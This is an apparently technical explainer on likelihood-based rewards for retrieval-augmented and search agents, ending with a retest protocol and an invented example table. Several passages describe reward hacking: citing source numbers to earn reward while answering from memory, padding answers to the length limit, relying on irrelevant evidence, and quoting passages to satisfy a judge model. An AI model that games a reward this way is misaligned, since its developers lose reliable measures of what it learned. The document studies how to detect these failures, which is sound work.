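IGPO doesn't separate the effect of the documents from everything else in a turn. If an agent recalls the answer while reasoning, the answer becomes more likely and the turn earns a reward. Guo and colleagues found signs of this when they used a language model to classify what each run relied on. The share of runs classified as relying mainly on memory rose during IGPO training and fell during CIPO training. On the test questions, 29.9% of IGPO runs and 41.9% of CIPO runs were classified as relying mainly on evidence.

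CTRL-RAG comes closer to the user's concern because it scores the answer the model actually gave. It deletes each supporting document in turn, finds the deletion that lowers the answer's log-probability most, and rewards the size of that drop. This requires labels for the supporting documents. Summing the drop over tokens favours long answers, and without a correction the model soon wrote repetitive text up to the length limit. Dividing by the number of tokens stopped the answers from growing but slowed learning, so Tan and colleagues divide by the square root of that number.

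A model can also earn this reward by faithfully repeating a document's mistake. To prevent that, they multiply the reward by 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Qwen3-8B, writing out its reasoning, averaged 83.6% accuracy after training on correctness alone, 83.8% with the likelihood reward alone and 85.0% with the product of the two. On a test that uses placeholders so that the model can't answer from memory, the figures were 86.7%, 88.1% and 89.4%.

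Closed-book accuracy stayed almost constant during CTRL-RAG training, so the model doesn't seem to have come to depend on documents by forgetting facts. However, the reward gave high scores to document numbers in the answer, such as the "2" in a citation, because the model could hardly predict them without the document. The model can therefore raise its reward by citing a source even if the rest of the answer came from memory.

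CIPO averages the log-probability difference over the $m$ tokens of the agent's next reasoning and query, $y$:

$$s_t = \frac{1}{m}\left[\log p(y \mid \text{results visible}) - \log p(y \mid \text{results masked})\right]$$

Like the persuasion score of Du and colleagues, this reward measures how much the results changed the agent's behaviour, not whether the change was an improvement, so irrelevant results can also earn a reward. With this reward alone, a 3B agent relied on irrelevant evidence in 31.7% of runs, compared with 12.4% when trained only on correct answers. Its average F1, which measures the overlap between its answers and the gold ones, still rose from 33.6% to 39.3%. Combining the two rewards reduced reliance on irrelevant evidence to 10.6% and raised F1 to 45.6%.

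*CFPO* (2026) applies the same idea to images, and *InfoPO* (2026) applies it to the feedback an agent receives from users. Both also keep a reward for the final outcome.

These methods can't be ranked by comparing scores from different papers. For a 3B model trained with IGPO, *IG-Search* reports an average F1 of 48.9%, taken from the IGPO paper, while Guo and colleagues measured 40.0%. That 8.9-point gap is larger than most of the improvements the papers report, and the search tools and training budgets differed between the two tests.

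### Why a reward can't also be the check

Training reinforces anything that raises the reward, which may be better use of the evidence but may also be longer queries, padded answers or weaker closed-book knowledge. The developer can't tell which of these happened from a higher score on the same measure, and so needs a test that the training did not use.

During IG-Search training, the average gain per search rose from about 0.15 to 0.61 nats, which shows that training raised the reward. The agent's search results also contained the gold answer more often than those of agents trained without the reward, which is better evidence that it had learned to search.

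Showing that the reward is higher on successful runs doesn't help much. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*, found larger total gains in searches that led to correct answers, and used the gains to decide which partial searches to continue. *CIGPO* (2026) reports an average total of 4.06 for correct answers and 2.10 for wrong ones, but warns that the correct answers may have come from easier questions.

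Guo and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge the agent's reasoning alongside the retrieved text. This is a separate check, but not a fully independent one. CIPO rewards reasoning that the retrieved text makes more likely, and an agent can produce such reasoning by repeating a passage. An agent that learned to quote passages before giving a remembered answer might do well on both the CIPO reward and the judge's assessment. Changing the deciding fact in the passage would reveal this, because the agent would still give the remembered answer.

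Developers can also leave the likelihood gain out of training. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, labelled the passages needed for 14,000 questions and rewarded each search that found a new part of the required evidence. The agent's average F1 was 54.3%, compared with 51.3% after training only on final answers. When the two agents found similar amounts of the evidence, they answered about equally well, so the reward seems to have improved searching rather than reading. A developer who uses such a reward can still use likelihoods as a check.

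### The retest

The developer should prepare the retest before starting the repair, using questions that appear in neither the original training nor the repair, and run it on the starting model, the fine-tuned model and the repaired model. It also helps to test a control model that received the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, because ordinary fine-tuning alone produced much of the improvement in the ParamMute experiments.

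1. Use a change of evidence that was absent from training. If the reward came from masking or deleting documents, change the deciding fact and check whether the answer follows. Cheng and colleagues did this with Search-G1. If the repair trained on altered names, delete the deciding sentence instead.
2. Try new kinds of conflict, such as changed numbers, reversed comparisons, and real documents that contradict the model's memory. One prompt presents the passage as someone's opinion and instructs the model to answer from it. In the tests in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, it raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on passages with several altered facts from 22.5% to 57.3%. On FaithEval, where the conflict lies in a chain of reasoning, accuracy fell from 53.1% to 15.1%.
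3. Measure closed-book accuracy on facts the model knew before the repair, and record the answers' log-probabilities as well. A model may still give the right answer but be much less sure of it.
4. Supply irrelevant evidence with questions that the model answers correctly closed-book. The answers should stay the same.
5. Supply wrong evidence, and score the replies by the behaviour the developer chose in advance for that kind of source. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can penalize a correct answer that contradicts a wrong document, so a model trained this way particularly needs this test.

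Suppose a developer tries two repairs on an assistant that uses company documents and web pages, and decides beforehand that it should reject false claims on the web. These results are invented:

| Test | Before repair | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows company documents edited as in training | 42% | 85% | 96% |
| Follows company documents edited in new ways | 45% | 74% | 50% |
| Answers correctly closed-book | 70% | 69% | 52% |
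| Keeps a correct closed-book answer when the document is irrelevant | 94% | 93% | 71% |
| Keeps a correct closed-book answer when a web page is false | 80% | 77% | 22% |

Repair B looks better on the kind of edit used in training but hardly helps with new edits, so the model has mostly learned to handle the training edits. The last two rows show over-correction, because the repaired model now gives up correct answers in response to text that should not change them. These rows count only questions that each model answers correctly closed-book, so forgetting can't directly explain the drops, but the developer should also compare the models on the questions that all of them answer correctly closed-book.

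The fall in closed-book accuracy is a separate problem. It matters little if the assistant always has a document, but much more if its searches sometimes fail. Repair A's drop from 80% to 77% on false web pages may be chance or slight over-correction, and the developer should have decided in advance how large a drop to accept.

If Repair B is the only one available, the developer could reduce the weight of the evidence reward, give that reward only for correct answers, or add training examples with irrelevant documents. Each change requires another retest. Choosing between repairs by their retest scores gradually turns the retest into a training signal too, so the developer should reserve one set of questions for testing the final version.
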